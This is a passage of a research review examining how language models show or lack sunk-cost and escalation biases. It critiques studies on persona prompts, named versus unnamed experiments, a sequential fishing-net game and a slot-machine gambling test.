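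The direction of the effect also needs checking. Malberg's formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan's does the reverse. For a positive score to mean the human bias in both, k must have opposite values, which on the escalation test are −1 for Malberg's formula and +1 for Kraishan's. If Kraishan kept the benchmark's −1, the models that appear to be reversed are escalating as people do.

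This is only a possibility, but the other results support it. The same slip would reverse the sign of every bias scored as a simple difference between two answers, and all five biases other than anchoring were negative on average. Anchoring might be unaffected because its score has to measure movement towards a number that can be above or below the model's own estimate. The framing score of −0.336 is also odd. Taken at face value, it would mean that models gave ratings about two points higher on a seven-point scale when a description stated the failure rate than when it stated the success rate. Across Malberg's 20 models, the framing effect averaged 0.41 in the usual direction.

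Kraishan notes the conflict with Malberg's results and suggests three possible reasons: newer models, fewer items per bias, and ten answers per version instead of one. Another possible reason is that k was unchanged. Anyone can settle this by checking the average ratings before k is used in the calculation, and Kraishan has released the test code and items.

The conclusion about thinking mostly holds even if the signs are wrong, because the main analysis ignores direction. However, the signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1, averaged over all six biases, fell slightly but significantly as the models used more thinking tokens. Kraishan interprets this as a move further from human behaviour. If the signs are wrong, thinking probably made these two models slightly more like people.

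### Missing the human bias is not the same as indifference

If the published signs are right, the models lack the human bias but still respond to who made the decision, which is irrelevant if the evidence is the same. Suppose a company lets a model reverse a decision whenever the model rates its intention to do so above 60%. With the ratings in the logistics example, the model would drop the new carrier if the prompt said "you chose it" and keep it if the prompt said "your colleague chose it". Dropping the carrier could be costly if its bad results were just bad luck. A company that tested only for the human bias would not notice this problem.

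Sunk costs can affect the probabilities a model assigns to its options even when its answers are all the same. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave the radar-blank plane question, in its original form and an edited one, to an AI decision model called Jev. Jev declined to invest in all 2,000 responses, so a count of the answers would show no sunk-cost effect. But the probability it assigned to investing was higher when the company had already spent money. In the original version, that probability rose from 1.00% to 7.12% when "No" was listed first and to 5.92% when "Yes" was. In the edited version, it rose from 0.00% to more than 9% in both orders.

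These increases look small because Jev was so close to certain. In log-odds, going from 1.00% to 7.12% is a shift of about 2. If past spending caused the same shift in a close case, where Jev would otherwise invest half the time, it would invest in about 88% of runs. Nobody has shown that the shift would carry over, but the example illustrates how a small increase near zero can reflect a large effect.

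Bose found almost no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B. Bose suggests that pride, loss aversion and anticipated regret may have no direct analogue in a test of this kind, but acknowledges that the experiment can't establish this. If that is right, extra thinking may have little to correct. But Bose counted answers, and nearly all were refusals to continue, so the experiment could have missed a shift like Jev's.

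### More thinking or different weights

Kraishan's two cleanest comparisons involve the least thinking. Kraishan tested Claude and GPT-5.1 with and without thinking on the same weights, but Claude averaged no more than 620 thinking tokens and GPT-5.1 about 117. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 thought for much longer, but they were compared with different models, so any difference could come from training. The experiment therefore never tests a large change in thinking within one model. Kraishan makes no claim about deliberation beyond roughly 3,400 tokens.

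It's also unclear how much the non-reasoning models deliberated. Malberg's original prompt lets a model reason freely before it picks an option, and a second call then extracts the choice. A model that writes out an analysis before answering has deliberated, even if it used no thinking tokens. If Kraishan's non-reasoning models could do this, the experiment partly compares hidden reasoning with visible reasoning, and we should expect a smaller difference between the two groups of models.

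Only one experiment from 2025 or 2026, a game in which researchers prompted models to reason step by step, seems to have varied the amount of reasoning in a test of either bias. The closest other study, *Late but Valuable* (2026), tested a later Claude model, Haiku 5.5, on problems where it had to decide whether to accept or continue. With thinking, the model chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases (56%), compared with 74 (6%) without. Thinking also reduced the losses from continuing when the model should have accepted. In an earlier run with only 36 problems, the model also did better with thinking, but the result was inconclusive.

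*Late but Valuable* measured how often the model was right, not whether past spending influenced it, so its results can't show whether continuing for too long was escalation. Unlike Malberg's problems, its problems have a best action that can be calculated, and thinking made a large difference on them. This suggests that thinking helps most when the model can calculate the answer instead of guessing.

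A sunk-cost test could use the same kind of problem in two versions, one with a past cost and one without, where the best action is the same in both. Suppose that when the best action is to stop, a model without thinking continues in 90% of runs of either version, while with thinking it continues in 45% of runs with the past cost and 35% without. Thinking would then have prevented more than half of the mistakes overall, but it would also have revealed a 10-point sunk-cost effect that was hidden when the model nearly always continued.

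## Whether models repeat what they have read about the experiment

Arkes and Blumer published the radar-blank plane vignette in 1985. Textbooks, lecture notes and blog posts have often described such experiments since, usually with the results, and developers train language models on such text. A model that answers a sunk-cost vignette as people do may therefore have the bias, or it may be repeating descriptions of the test from its training data. Bose built the PsyAgentBench benchmark in 2026 to separate these possibilities. Its sunk-cost results were at or near zero in every condition, but are harder to interpret than they look.

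### Four explanations for a human-like answer

The simplest explanation is that the model has learned a general tendency toward sunk-cost reasoning from human writing. People often write things like "we've come too far to stop now", and a model trained to predict such text may learn the reasoning along with the words. Huang and colleagues give the same explanation for cognitive biases in general.

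The model may instead choose to finish the plane because it recalls the published result, having been trained on text that included both the vignette and the finding that most students made that choice. If this were the only reason, the model would have no tendency to continue failing projects that weren't described in its training data.

A model that doesn't remember the particular story could still work out that it is in an experiment and act as subjects are expected to. People sometimes do this too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which audits experiments on simulated societies of language models, reports that the psychologist Martin Orne found in 1959 that an effect appeared only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

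Finally, the prompt may contain a cue. One experiment in the PIMMUR audit told its models to "demonstrate confirmation bias". The experiments by Barkett and colleagues contain a subtler cue of the same kind, an executive whose career and stock options depend on Division A.

These explanations predict different things when an experimenter names the experiment in the prompt, or keeps its structure and replaces its content.

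| Explanation | If the prompt names the experiment | If invented content replaces the original |
|---|---|---|
| General disposition | Little change | Little change |
| Recall of a published result | Perhaps a larger effect, since the name helps recall | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| Acting as a subject | The effect appears or grows | Little change, if the model still knows which experiment it is in |
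| Following a cue | The effect appears if the name is the cue | Little change, if the cue stays in the prompt |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and naming the experiment can't separate the last two explanations. A prompt that mentions "the Asch conformity experiment" identifies a famous study, but a model could also treat the word "conformity" as an instruction.

Whether a model is repeating what it has read matters in practice because companies want to know how it will treat their own projects, which no textbook describes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that if models resemble people only because the scenario was in the training data, the resemblance is a poor guide to other scenarios. Researchers rarely check whether their scenarios were in the training data or repeat a test on new ones.

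### Why a null result is ambiguous too

Writers who explain sunk costs usually advise ignoring them, and the common name for the error, the sunk-cost fallacy, already calls it a mistake. A model trained on such text has seen the correct answer many times. If it shows no effect on a vignette, it may have learned to ignore past spending everywhere, or it may only have learned to give the correct answer when a question looks like it is about sunk costs.

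Testing every combination of the two manipulations can distinguish these cases, provided the scenario is close enough for an effect to appear. The table shows the sunk-cost effect, in percentage points, for three imaginary models.

| Model | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores past spending everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remembers the answer to this vignette | 0 | 0 | +20 | +20 |
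| Knows the rule but needs a reminder | +20 | 0 | +20 | 0 |

A researcher who tested only the textbook vignette, without naming it, would find no bias in the first two models, although the second is biased on unfamiliar scenarios. The third model would look unbiased if the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

Naming the experiment also works differently for sunk cost than for conformity. Accounts of Asch's experiment mostly describe what people did, so a model influenced by the name should conform. Accounts of sunk costs also advise people to ignore them, so seeing the name should make a model continue more often if it acts like a typical subject, but less often if it follows the advice. If a model does some of each, the two effects could cancel out.

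A warning does not always help. On the tests that Huang and colleagues took from Malberg's benchmark, instructions meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

### How PsyAgentBench works

Bose adapted seven classic psychology experiments for language models and completed the full comparison for five of them, including sunk cost. Each experiment has twelve conditions, which combine two ways of presenting the task, two kinds of content and three persona settings.

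In the named conditions, the prompt tells the model which experiment it is in. In the unnamed conditions, the prompt presents the same task as routine work, without psychological vocabulary. The content is either the textbook version or an invented version with the same structure. The invented version of the conformity test uses strings of symbols instead of the lines that Asch's participants compared, and that of the sunk-cost test uses made-up projects instead of the familiar business story. Fictional documents can serve the same purpose in tests of search agents.

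The prompt then gives the model either no persona or a one-sentence description of the warm or skeptical persona from Bose's experiment on returning favours. The warm persona "values group harmony highly" and the skeptical one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". Psychologists would call these high and low agreeableness, but Bose treats them only as instructions because their wording overlaps with the behaviour that some of the experiments measure.

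Bose wrote the invented content to have little in common with likely training data, but couldn't verify that it was absent from that data. A model may also recognise the structure of a new story if it closely resembles the original. So invented content can rule out word-for-word recall, but a model may still have learned how experiments of this type usually turn out.

### Conformity appears when the prompt names it

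In Asch's experiment, people judged which of three lines matched a reference line after several accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants went along with the group. In Bose's test, the models read scripted wrong answers from other participants before giving their own. The table shows how often models without a persona copied the wrong answer, with 120 trials in each condition.

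| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group, but it did so in 100 of 120 trials when the prompt named it. In some of those 100 trials, the model identified the correct line and then changed its answer to match the group, so it had not misjudged the lengths.

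A general tendency to conform doesn't fit this result, because it should have appeared without the name too. Recall of the published statistic doesn't fit well either, since 83.3% is more than twice the human rate of about 37% that Bose uses for comparison. The result could still come from the model acting as a subject or following the word "conformity".

In the invented version, with symbols in place of lines, the rate in the named condition was 39.2%, almost exactly the human figure. Someone who had run only that condition could have reported that gpt-oss-120B conforms about as much as people do, but the other three conditions show that the match is a coincidence.

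The choice between lines and symbols made the largest difference for Llama 3.3 70B with the agreeable persona. When the prompt named the experiment, this model conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with symbols, as would be expected if it recalled the original experiment. With the same persona, gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. The two models are not fully comparable, because the Llama models erred in up to 10% of symbol trials even without a group to follow, while gpt-oss-120B made almost no errors.

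The pattern was different for framing, where the model chose between a sure option and a gamble, described either as gains or as losses. Without the name, gpt-oss-120B almost always took the sure option under both descriptions, and the framing effect was only 2 points. With the name, the effect was 62 points on the textbook scenario and 79 on the invented one. If the model were recalling the textbook result, the effect would be larger on the textbook scenario, but with only one scenario of each kind, some other feature of the stories could explain the difference.

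### Twelve sunk-cost conditions

The sunk-cost test compares how often gpt-oss-120B continues a project with and without a sentence about prior investment. Each value is the difference between those two rates, and a difference of 0.350 would match Bose's human baseline.

| Content | Experiment named | Agreeable persona | No persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
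| Textbook | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Invented | No | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.013 |
| Invented | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.019 |

With 160 answers to each version, one answer changes the proportion by 0.00625. The three non-zero values are therefore differences of one, two and three answers, and two of them are in the reversed direction. Bose concludes that the sunk-cost effect is absent under every manipulation, which agrees with Pagliaro's weak results in eight other models.

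The grid contains nothing like a 35-point effect. It also gives some evidence that gpt-oss-120B doesn't act out every experiment the prompt names. In the conformity test, naming the experiment did lead the model to give answers it had just identified as wrong, and in the framing test, it moved the model away from a nearly unanimous choice. But if the model always behaved like a subject in the named experiment, naming the sunk-cost experiment should have made it continue more often when money had already gone into the project. That didn't happen, perhaps because most accounts of sunk costs also include the advice to stop.

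The human baseline is less useful here because Bose told the models that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, and Arkes and Blumer didn't tell their participants this. Bose didn't test the new prompts on people, who might also have abandoned the project almost every time if they had read the same advice.

### What the zeros say about the floor

Bose's table gives only differences, but it has so many exact zeros that gpt-oss-120B is very unlikely to have continued in half of all runs both with and without a mention of past spending. Bose ran the model at a temperature of 0.7 to get some variation between answers, so at that rate the two versions of the prompt would usually have produced slightly different counts. Two sets of 160 answers would match exactly only about 4% of the time, and nine or more matches in twelve conditions would occur by chance less than once in a billion attempts.

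Even a continuation rate of 1% would be too high to explain why the counts matched in nine of the twelve conditions. At that rate, they would match in about 23% of conditions, and the probability of nine or more matches would be roughly 1 in 4,000. At a rate of 0.1%, about nine matches would be expected, so the answers were probably almost unanimous.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to end in "continue". The counts would also match if some detail that differed between prompts made the model always continue in some and always stop in others. The overall rate of continuing could then be anywhere between 0% and 100%. But each prompt would already be at 0% or 100%, so a sentence about past spending would still have had almost no room to change the answer.

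Unanimous answers could also mean that the model always continued, but this is unlikely because the prompts recommended stopping. In commenting on the zeros, Bose cites the confidence limit for an observed rate of zero, which also suggests that the model never continued. Readers can check this by counting the "continue" answers to each version in Bose's published trial-level data.

If a model almost never chooses to continue, a large effect of past spending could go undetected, as nearly happened with the decision model Jev. If gpt-oss-120B continued in 1 of 10,000 runs without past spending, a shift in log-odds as large as Jev's would raise the rate to about 7 in 10,000. The 1,920 answers that followed a mention of past spending would then include only one or two more decisions to continue.

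If nearly every answer is "stop", the crossed design can't distinguish between a general disposition to stop, a remembered warning and real indifference to past spending, because all three produce differences near zero, whatever the content. Replacing a familiar project with an invented one doesn't help if both prompts contain the same advice.

The three non-zero values are all in the disagreeable persona's column. If they had landed in the grid at random, all three would fall in a given persona's column about 2% of the time. An instruction to be comfortable disagreeing may occasionally lead the model to reject the prompt's advice. The same persona had a much stronger effect in the unnamed framing test, where it reduced a nearly unanimous choice to about 50%. This is only weak evidence because it rests on so few answers.

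### Personality instructions and another floor

He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, also tested sunk-cost scenarios with short personality instructions. They used GPT-4 to generate at least 1,000 scenarios, such as whether to keep a gym membership or stay in a degree programme after bad experiences. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3 for a yes-or-no answer, either with no persona or with one of the Big Five personality traits.

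He and Liu, unlike Bose, report how often the models chose to continue both with and without a past investment, at least for GPT-4o and the Llama models. Without a past investment, these three models never continued under any persona. With one, the Llama models still never continued, while GPT-4o did so in 0.8% of cases when its persona was extraverted, in 1.9% when it was agreeable, and never otherwise. He and Liu describe the sunk-cost effect as minimal, but the zero rate without a past investment is a floor effect.

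The zeros are even less informative because He and Liu ran the models at temperature zero. A past investment could raise the probability of "Yes" from 5% to 45% in every scenario without changing any answer.

GPT-4o continued only when it had both the agreeable persona and the past investment, and the increase was small. Bose found nothing similar with an agreeable persona in gpt-oss-120B. The GPT-4o result does not establish that agreeable models are prone to sunk-cost bias, since the scenarios share templates and a few scenarios could account for all the "Yes" answers.

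### Controls still to run

Of the missing controls Bose lists, the most useful is probably giving the model the wrong name for the experiment. A researcher could give a model the conformity task but tell it that the experiment is about anchoring. If the model still followed the group, mentioning any psychology experiment would be enough to make it act like a subject, whereas if it stopped, the effect would depend on naming the conformity experiment specifically.

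A sunk-cost prompt could describe the experiment as a study of perseverance. A model that took this as a hint should choose to continue more often, both with and without past spending. This response would show up as a sunk-cost effect only if the hint raised the two rates of continuing by different amounts.

Bose also proposes leaving out the name but keeping structural features that might reveal the experiment. For the personas, Bose suggests describing behaviour instead of traits, and trying a persona with only a name. The name-only persona would show whether having any identity changes the answers, or whether the model is responding to phrases such as "values group harmony highly".

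More scenarios would also help. Each experiment has one fixed textbook scenario and one fixed invented one, so any difference in results between them could come from an incidental feature of either story.

The sunk-cost results also come from a single model, gpt-oss-120B. Bose ran only the conformity experiment on the two Llama models, which responded quite differently from gpt-oss-120B when the prompt named the experiment. The Llama models, or newer models, might not produce the same sunk-cost results.

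The scenario first needs payoffs that make the decision close when there is no past spending. The twelve existing conditions could then test what Bose designed them to test.

### Recognition without a name

A model may recognise an experiment even when the prompt leaves out its name. *The PIMMUR Principles*, in its September 2026 version, covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were asked to infer each simulation's purpose from its instructions, and they were right in 65.2% of cases.

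In an earlier pilot with 39 papers, models such as GPT-4o were right in 50.8% of cases. The PIMMUR researchers take the increase since then as a sign that the problem grows as models become more capable. This is plausible, but the two sets of studies differ, which may explain part of the increase.

Recognition also varied by subject. The models identified about 84% of simulations based on strategic games and social dilemmas. Only 36% of the studies on cognitive bias in social contexts, the category closest to Bose's experiments, had their purpose recognised by at least half of the models. Sunk cost wasn't a separate category, so none of these rates applies directly to it.

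A model that can identify an experiment when asked may also not recognise it while doing the task, because the question implies that there is a purpose to find. Even if the model does recognise the experiment, its behaviour may not change. Asch's experiment is among the most famous in psychology, yet gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt left out the name. Either it didn't recognise the experiment, or recognising it wasn't enough to make it conform.

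To check whether a model recognizes the experiment, a researcher could collect its answers to a sunk-cost test, then show it the same prompts in fresh conversations and ask what they test. If the sunk-cost effect differed between the prompts the model recognized and those it didn't, recognition would be a likely reason. The question has to come after the answers, because asking it first would prompt the model to identify the experiment before answering.

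### Pretraining or instruction tuning

A chat model first learns to predict a very large body of text (pretraining), then learns from examples of requests and good answers (instruction tuning). A human-like bias could enter at either stage, and comparing a model before and after tuning is the obvious way to find out which.

There is little direct evidence of this kind for sunk cost or escalation. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models but tested neither bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) came closer by including Malberg's escalation test among 32 biases. The researchers tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the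 order of the training examples.

Across all 32 biases, models that shared pretraining were more alike than models that shared instruction data. On a measure of how well the models separate into groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases, though even grouping by pretraining separates the models only weakly.

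The escalation scores don't show this pattern. Each cell in the table gives the scores for the three seeds, and a positive score means the effect is in the same direction as in humans.

| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.05, 0.09, 0.04 | 0.00, −0.01, 0.00 |
| T5-11B | 0.00, 0.00, 0.03 | −0.03, 0.11, 0.03 |

The average escalation score is 0.03 for OLMo over its six runs and 0.02 for T5. Grouped by instruction data, the average is 0.04 for Tulu-2 and 0.02 for Flan. Neither pretraining nor instruction data has a clear influence on scores this close to zero. Itzhak and colleagues also give no escalation score for either model before tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether tuning creates, reveals or removes the bias.

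T5 models with the same pretraining and the same Flan instruction data have scores ranging from −0.03 to 0.11 because of the random seed alone. That range is nearly as wide as the one across all 20 models in Malberg's benchmark, from 0.00 to 0.17. Larger models may be more stable, but small differences in escalation between two models needn't reflect anything their developers did differently.

Researchers could study this question directly with OLMo because its developers have published its training data. They could search the data for the radar-blank plane and for advice about sunk costs, then test the model on both familiar and invented projects, before and after instruction tuning. Training a copy without those passages would show whether they affect the model's answers, although it would cost far more than any experiment with prompts.

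## Persistence with a chosen goal in a sequential game

In Staw's task, as Barkett and colleagues gave it to o4-mini, the model makes the investment itself but has only two decisions to make. In a longer game, a model can build up an investment through its own choices and has many chances to abandon it. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) ran such a game on five models as a side experiment in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, a larger study of how models choose goals.

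### Filling nets

The game comes from a brain-imaging study of 30 people by Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (the vmPFC is a region at the front of the brain). Players fill fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish. Each round, the game offers a quantity of each animal, and the player takes one. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so taking the same animal again adds to the catch, while taking a different one empties the net before the new catch goes in. A full net earns a point, worth 25 pence to the human players, and is replaced with an empty one. People played 300 rounds in the scanner and another 100 outside it.

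The offers start at about 6 and drift slightly from round to round. In any round, each animal's offer also has a 10% chance of jumping up and a 10% chance of jumping down, to a value 3 to 9 points above or below where it started. Some offers are negative and take animals out of the net. The nets hold between 12 and 72 animals, and people needed about seven rounds on average to fill one. Players with a half-full net of crab therefore often see the crab offer drop sharply, or another animal become plentiful, and must decide whether to give up their catch.

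All 30 people stuck with their current animal longer than a near-optimal strategy would. They also became more reluctant to switch as the net filled up, beyond what the strategy justified.

### When giving up a catch pays

The example prompt that Molinaro and colleagues publish has an empty net with a capacity of 33 and offers of 5.2989 crab, 5.2569 octopus and 4.4532 fish. Suppose a player takes crab and has 20 in the net after four rounds. The crab offer then drops to 2 and the octopus offer jumps to 9. (Everything after the first offers is invented.)

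If the offers stayed at those values, the player would need seven rounds to collect the remaining 13 crab. Filling the net with octopus from nothing would take four rounds, so throwing away the 20 crab would save three.

The sunk cost is the four rounds already played. The 20 crab aren't a sunk cost, because they still have value to a player who continues. They reduce the amount left to collect from 33 to 13, and the calculation fully accounts for this.

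In the real game, the offers would keep changing. Over the six rounds after this one, there is a 47% chance that the crab offer jumps up at least once, and the same chance that it jumps down. Holton and colleagues account for this with a "tree-search" model, which simulates many possible sequences of future offers using the game's true probabilities and averages the number of rounds each animal would take to fill the net. The animal with the lowest average is approximately the best choice.

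The value of switching is then

V = average rounds to fill the net by staying − average rounds by switching to the best alternative

so V is the number of rounds that switching saves. Holton and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's choices:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁V)))

Here β₁ measures how strongly the player responds to the rounds saved, and β₀ measures the player's general tendency to switch or stay. The player is equally likely to switch or stay when V equals −β₀/β₁, the indifference point, which Holton and colleagues use as their measure of persistence bias. It is 0 for an unbiased player and negative for one who switches too early.

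If the simulations also put the saving in the crab example at three rounds, a player with an indifference point of 3 would switch half the time. An unbiased player with a β₁ of 1 would switch 95% of the time.

A player can also switch at the right moment but pick the wrong animal. Molinaro and colleagues separately measured how often players who switched away from an inferior animal chose the better of the other two. Picking at random would give 50%.

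### Results for five models

Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 40 times, ten times on each of four sets of offers from the human study. Models read the offers as numbers with four decimal places, whereas people saw bars of different lengths. Each prompt also listed the earlier rounds.

| Player | Indifference point (rounds) | Nets filled in 300 rounds | Best alternative chosen when switching |
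|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches | Fewer than any human | Too few switches |

The clearest result is from GPT-5, which was more persistent than the human in 80% of all possible pairings of a GPT-5 run with a human player. It ended with two fewer nets than people did, about 5% of the human total. This was probably because it switched too late, since it chose about as well as people when it did switch.

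Qwen3 32B had about the same persistence bias as people but filled 4.5 fewer nets. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that this is because it picked the wrong animal twice as often when it switched. It may also have been less consistent about when to switch. The indifference point doesn't measure this, because it is a ratio. For example, two players could both have an indifference point of 3, but one could have a β₁ of 2 and the other 0.3. When switching would take two rounds longer than persisting, the first player almost never switches, but the second does so 18% of the time and gives up many good catches. Reporting β₁ for each model would show how much of Qwen's shortfall comes from this inconsistency.

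Noise could also explain the result for Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict human choices. Two of the three options always involve switching, so a player who chooses at random switches two-thirds of the time. If a player chose at random when V was 0 and responded only weakly to the rounds saved (a β₁ of 0.41), its indifference point would be −1.68, the same as Centaur's. Centaur also often failed to name one of the available animals, so the researchers had to sample its answer again. Its negative indifference point therefore isn't good evidence of a reversed bias.

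Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each, so its indifference point is in theory infinite. Molinaro and colleagues say that it also chose less efficiently than people after switching, but ten switches are too few to establish this.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the human average on all three measures. Holton and colleagues had published their data, so Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini was trained on it. Rerunning the game with newly generated offers would be an easy way to check.

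### How much the models reasoned

Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort in their main experiment, and they describe the fishing game's set-up as similar. They give no reasoning setting for the other four models, only a temperature of 1. Google doesn't let users turn thinking off completely in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini may have deliberated more than GPT-5 before each choice. This could partly explain why it did better.

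The researchers tried step-by-step prompting, with up to 100 words of reasoning per choice, only in their main experiment, a game about brewing potions. In the fishing game, they asked for a choice straight away, so we don't know whether GPT-5 would persist less if it first worked out the number of rounds, as in the crab example.

The potion game doesn't support a clear prediction either. Players choose which of six potions to attempt, then guess the ingredients. With step-by-step prompting, the share of trials in which a model attempted the same potion as before fell from 94% to 69% for Qwen and from 53% to 30% for Gemini, but rose from 93% to 98% for GPT-5. Repeating a potion isn't necessarily a mistake, since a player who has found one recipe can succeed with it every time.

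### Other reasons to keep choosing crab

A model might choose crab again because its context contains "You chose crab" many times. Language models are good at continuing patterns, and a long list of identical choices is a strong pattern. Claude's behaviour in the potion game fits this explanation, since it attempted the same potion as before in 93% of trials but brewed it correctly in only 7%. Claude also preferred whichever potion was listed first, but a preference for the first option can't explain the fishing result, because the fishing game shuffles the animals every round.

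To test whether context length mattered in the potion game, Molinaro and colleagues limited the history the models could see to as few as 12 of the 188 trials. This hardly changed which potions the models chose. The repetition therefore doesn't seem to require a long history, though a dozen identical lines might be enough to cause it.

The sampling temperature can matter much more. Centaur repeated its previous potion in 35% of trials at temperature 1 and in 99% at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 might also turn Centaur from the least persistent model in the fishing game into one of the most persistent.

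In the fishing game, the first choice for each new net can test for repetition. The net is still empty, so there is nothing to abandon. A model that takes crab again when octopus offers clearly more is following a habit, and the same habit could explain its persistence later in the net. None of the three published measures covers these opening choices, but the researchers could count them from their existing data.

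A model may also use a rule that is too simple. Holton and colleagues compared the tree search with three simpler strategies, which give different answers in the crab example:

| Strategy | Crab | Octopus | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the largest offer | 2 | 9 | Switch |
| Have the most in the net after this round | 22 | 9 | Stay |
| Fill the largest share of what remains | 2/13, or 15% | 9/33, or 27% | Switch |

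A player who maximises what is in the net after each round will look strongly committed. Even after an upward jump, offers seldom go far above 15, so once the net holds more than that, this player will almost never switch. This happens because the player looks no more than one round ahead, not because of attachment to past effort. A player who always takes the largest offer ignores what is in the net and will seem to switch too readily.

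The tree search predicted people's choices better than all the simpler strategies, so short-sightedness is unlikely to explain the human bias. Molinaro and colleagues report no such comparison for the language models. GPT-5 had little opportunity to calculate and may have used a rule closer to the second one in the table.

Holton and colleagues explain the human bias through attention. As a net filled, improvements in the other animals' offers lost influence on people's choices faster than changes in the current animal's offer did. In a separate memory task, people also recalled the current animal's on-screen position better than the other animals' positions, and those with a larger memory advantage tended to persist more (a correlation of 0.50). Researchers could test for a similar pattern in a model by estimating separately how much it responds to the current offer and to the alternatives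 as the net fills.

Finally, preferring to finish can be reasonable. The tree search uses the exact probability of each jump, whereas the prompt includes only the statement that offers "can sometimes jump dramatically". A player who expects a collapsed offer to recover soon has a reason to wait. For people, comparing the options again every round also takes effort, and Holton and colleagues note that ignoring distractions is probably useful outside the laboratory. In this game, though, persistence hurt performance. Five patients with damage to the vmPFC persisted less and filled each net in 0.76 fewer rounds than patients with damage elsewhere, although the group was very small.

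### Separating past effort from reluctance to switch

A positive indifference point shows reluctance to switch, but not that past effort is the reason. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (2021), a theoretical paper, treats the bias as a penalty for quitting that grows with the cost already invested. Applied to the fishing game, the saving needed before a player is willing to switch would be

required saving = c + λ × rounds invested

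where c is a constant reluctance to switch and λ is the sunk-cost effect. A player with c = 3 and λ = 0 always needs a saving of three rounds. Another, with c = 0 and λ = 0.75, also needs three rounds after investing four, but needs less than one round after investing one and six after investing eight. If both players usually face the decision about four rounds in, their indifference points will be similar, though only the second has a sunk-cost bias.

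The human players became more reluctant as the net filled. But a fuller net is also closer to completion, so past effort and closeness to the goal increase together, as they do in the radar-blank plane vignette. Molinaro and colleagues report only the overall indifference point for the models. Even if a model's reluctance grew with the catch, the short-sighted rule in the table would produce the same pattern.

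A better test would keep the catch the same and change how long it took. In both versions the player collects 20 crab, starting with 6 in the first round. In one, the player collects the other 14 in the second round. In the other, the player collects 2 in each of the next seven rounds. Both players then have the same offers, net size and number of rounds remaining, so the best choice is the same. If a model stays more often after eight rounds than after two, the extra rounds are probably influencing it. The experimenter could create both versions with a prefilled history, a record of earlier rounds written into the prompt as if the model had played them. Researchers have used this technique to give search agents a record of failed searches.

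The second version also contains more lines recording that the model chose crab, so repetition could still produce a difference. A third version could show the same eight rounds but have the game choose crab automatically for the first six, without counting them against the player's allowance of rounds. The text would then repeat "crab" just as often, but the player would have used only two rounds.

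### Chasing losses on a slot machine

Gambling games also give a model repeated chances to stop. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so each bet loses 10% of the stake on average. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. In one condition every bet was $10, and in the other the model could bet anything from $5 to $100.

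All six models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets. Bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and from 5% to 72% with variable bets. Larger maximum bets don't seem to fully explain the difference. Lee and colleagues gave three of the models the same maximum under both rules, and bankruptcy rates were still, on average, 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the model could choose to bet less.

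Lee and colleagues measure loss chasing by the share of a model's balance that it bets. After a loss, this share rose by an average of 58% with variable bets and 10% with fixed ones. But the share can rise even if the model bets the same amount. A $10 bet is 10% of $100 and, after a loss, 11% of $90. If a player with $100 bets $37, loses and bets $37 again, the share rises from 37% to 59%, an increase of about 59%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the share as a measure of exposure to risk.

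Random variation also pushes the measure up, because every fall in the share counts as zero. For example, a player who bets either 10% or 20% of the balance at random would double the share after a quarter of losses. The measure would record no change after the rest, so the average rise would be 25% even though the player ignores losses. In the experiment, the share also rose by 28% after wins when bets were variable, so some of the rise after losses may be unrelated to losing.

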